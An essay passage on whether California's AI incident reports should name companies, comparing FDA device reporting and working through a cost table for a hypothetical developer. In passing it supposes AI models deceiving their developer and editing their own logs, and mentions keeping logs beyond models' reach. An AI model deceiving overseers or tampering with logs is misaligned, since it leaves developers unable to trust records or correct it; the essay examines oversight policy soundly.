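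AI developers have more room than hospitals to judge whether an incident is reportable. Larkmoor's lawyers could disagree in good faith about whether Heron 4 had deceived anyone, while surgeons can hardly dispute that they operated on the wrong knee. Fear of bad headlines would probably lead the lawyers to read the definition more narrowly, without lying or concealing anything they believed was reportable.

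This makes naming more likely to deter reports about AI than reports about hospitals or staplers. But clearer rules would reduce the problem. Cal OES could follow the Minnesota association's example and publish advice on borderline cases, without saying whether any of them came from a real filing.

Anonymity also removes only some of a company's reasons to keep quiet. Cal OES knows who filed each report and may pass it to other officials, so a company that fears a lawsuit from the Attorney General has almost as much reason for caution as it would if the public report named it.

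### Whether the reports lead to learning

The FDA had millions of reports, but many of the people who could have learned from them didn't know they existed. ECRI's device experts hadn't heard of the program, and neither had an engineer who investigated device-related injuries for several health systems. Using secrecy to encourage frank reports has very little benefit if the regulator tells nobody what they contain.

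Outsiders also notice things officials miss. Arnold and Llerena write that public discussion of the Hugging Face attack, including by employees of OpenAI and its competitors, identified many of the questions investigators needed to ask. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a review protocol, warns that health systems have less opportunity to learn and act early when the details of harmful events aren't public.

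Researchers can use individual reports in ways nobody planned. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* drew on 14 years of MAUDE reports, which include the device, the manufacturer, and a written account of each event. The quality of such research depends on the quality of the records. Homa Alemzadeh, a computer engineer who was using MAUDE to study surgical robots, told KFF Health News that she hadn't known about the reporting exemptions. The maker of one such robot had filed a single report representing about 1,400 alleged injuries.

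A summary can still convey the most useful lessons, such as advice to keep logs where models can't edit them. But the public depends on Cal OES to recognize them. If its staff overlook a pattern, outside researchers can't find it because they don't have the reports.

Accountability is harder to replace. When the public can't tell which company had an incident, customers can't switch to a competitor, so officials have to put pressure on the company instead. The public therefore loses more by not knowing the name when the agency can do less by itself. LawAI observes that Cal OES lacks clear powers to make companies change their behavior, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. The FDA could move staplers to a stricter class once it decided they were dangerous, but if Cal OES concluded that Larkmoor's monitoring was dangerously weak,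 it might be able to do little except tell other officials.

### Six companies share the blame

Anonymity changes a company's incentives by shifting some of the reputational damage from an incident onto other companies. Suppose that an incident at Larkmoor does 60 units of damage. If Cal OES names Larkmoor, Larkmoor bears all 60. If Cal OES doesn't, and the public suspects Larkmoor and five other companies equally, Larkmoor bears 10 and the five companies that did nothing wrong bear 50 between them.

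Now suppose Larkmoor could conceal the incident. There is a 30% chance that someone would expose it, and Larkmoor would then lose 100, because people dislike cover-ups and the state could fine Larkmoor. The expected loss from concealment is therefore 30.

| | If Cal OES names companies | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to Larkmoor of reporting | 60 | 10 |
| Cost to the other five if Larkmoor reports | 0 | 50 |
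| Expected cost to Larkmoor of concealing | 30 | 30 |
| Larkmoor's cheaper choice | Conceal | Report |
| Most it would spend to prevent the incident | 30 | 10 |

With these numbers, anonymity makes Larkmoor more honest but more careless. If better monitoring could have prevented the incident at a cost of 20, Larkmoor would have bought it only if it expected Cal OES to name companies. If the monitoring had cost 40, Larkmoor wouldn't have bought it under either rule, but under anonymity the state would at least have learned about the incident.

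If the chance of exposure rises to 70%, concealment costs Larkmoor 70, so it reports the incident even if Cal OES will name it. It would also spend up to 60 on prevention. Therefore, a state that gets better at finding concealed incidents, for example by protecting whistleblowers or requiring nil reports, has less need to promise companies anonymity.

The example depends on several assumptions, and some of them are doubtful:

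- **The damage is 60 under both rules.** The public may care less about an incident at an unnamed company, or may lose trust in the whole industry.
- **People suspect six companies equally.** LawAI wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers. If the public suspected only two companies and one was responsible, it would bear 30. A company with a famous past incident might also take most of the blame for somebody else's.
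- **Nobody can clear its name.** If three innocent companies convincingly deny involvement, the remaining three bear 20 each. If all five do, Larkmoor bears the full 60.
- **Only reputation matters.** Larkmoor's staff may want to prevent harm for its own sake, and its customers may demand safeguards whatever the state publishes.

Innocent companies have a good reason to issue denials, so the protection of anonymity may not last. They also have a reason to push for better safety across the industry, since one company's failure can hurt the others. But they can't put pressure on the company responsible if they don't know which one it is.

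### Security and trade secrets

Naming companies can also cause harms that the example leaves out. If Cal OES announced that Larkmoor's models could edit their own logs, a hacker would learn both the weakness and where to find it. A competitor might learn that Larkmoor had an unreleased model that could do this. These harms could easily outweigh the public's interest in an immediate announcement.

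Most of the danger comes from combining the name with the technical details. MAUDE shows that an agency can publish company names with accounts of failures and still exclude trade secrets. Cal OES could in principle name Larkmoor without describing the weakness, or wait until Larkmoor had fixed it. Neither option would be completely safe. If the report listed three companies and also mentioned log tampering at three companies, readers could infer that they were the same three.

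Cal OES can't try this under the current law, which requires anonymized information. If legislators reconsidered the rule, they could set different requirements for different kinds of incident. An incident that injures someone outside the company often leaves witnesses, medical records or a lawsuit, so the company has less chance of concealing it, and naming the company is less likely to deter it from reporting. The public also has a stronger claim to know who was responsible. A model that deceives its developer on an internal server may leave no outside evidence, so the state has more reason to offer anonymity in exchange for a report.

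The FDA now makes a similar distinction. It still lets manufacturers of thousands of device types summarize malfunctions, but the summaries appear in MAUDE, and the program excludes deaths and serious injuries. For AI, the drawback is that a company's systems could repeatedly deceive in dangerous ways, and the public wouldn't learn the company's name until one of these deceptions injured someone.
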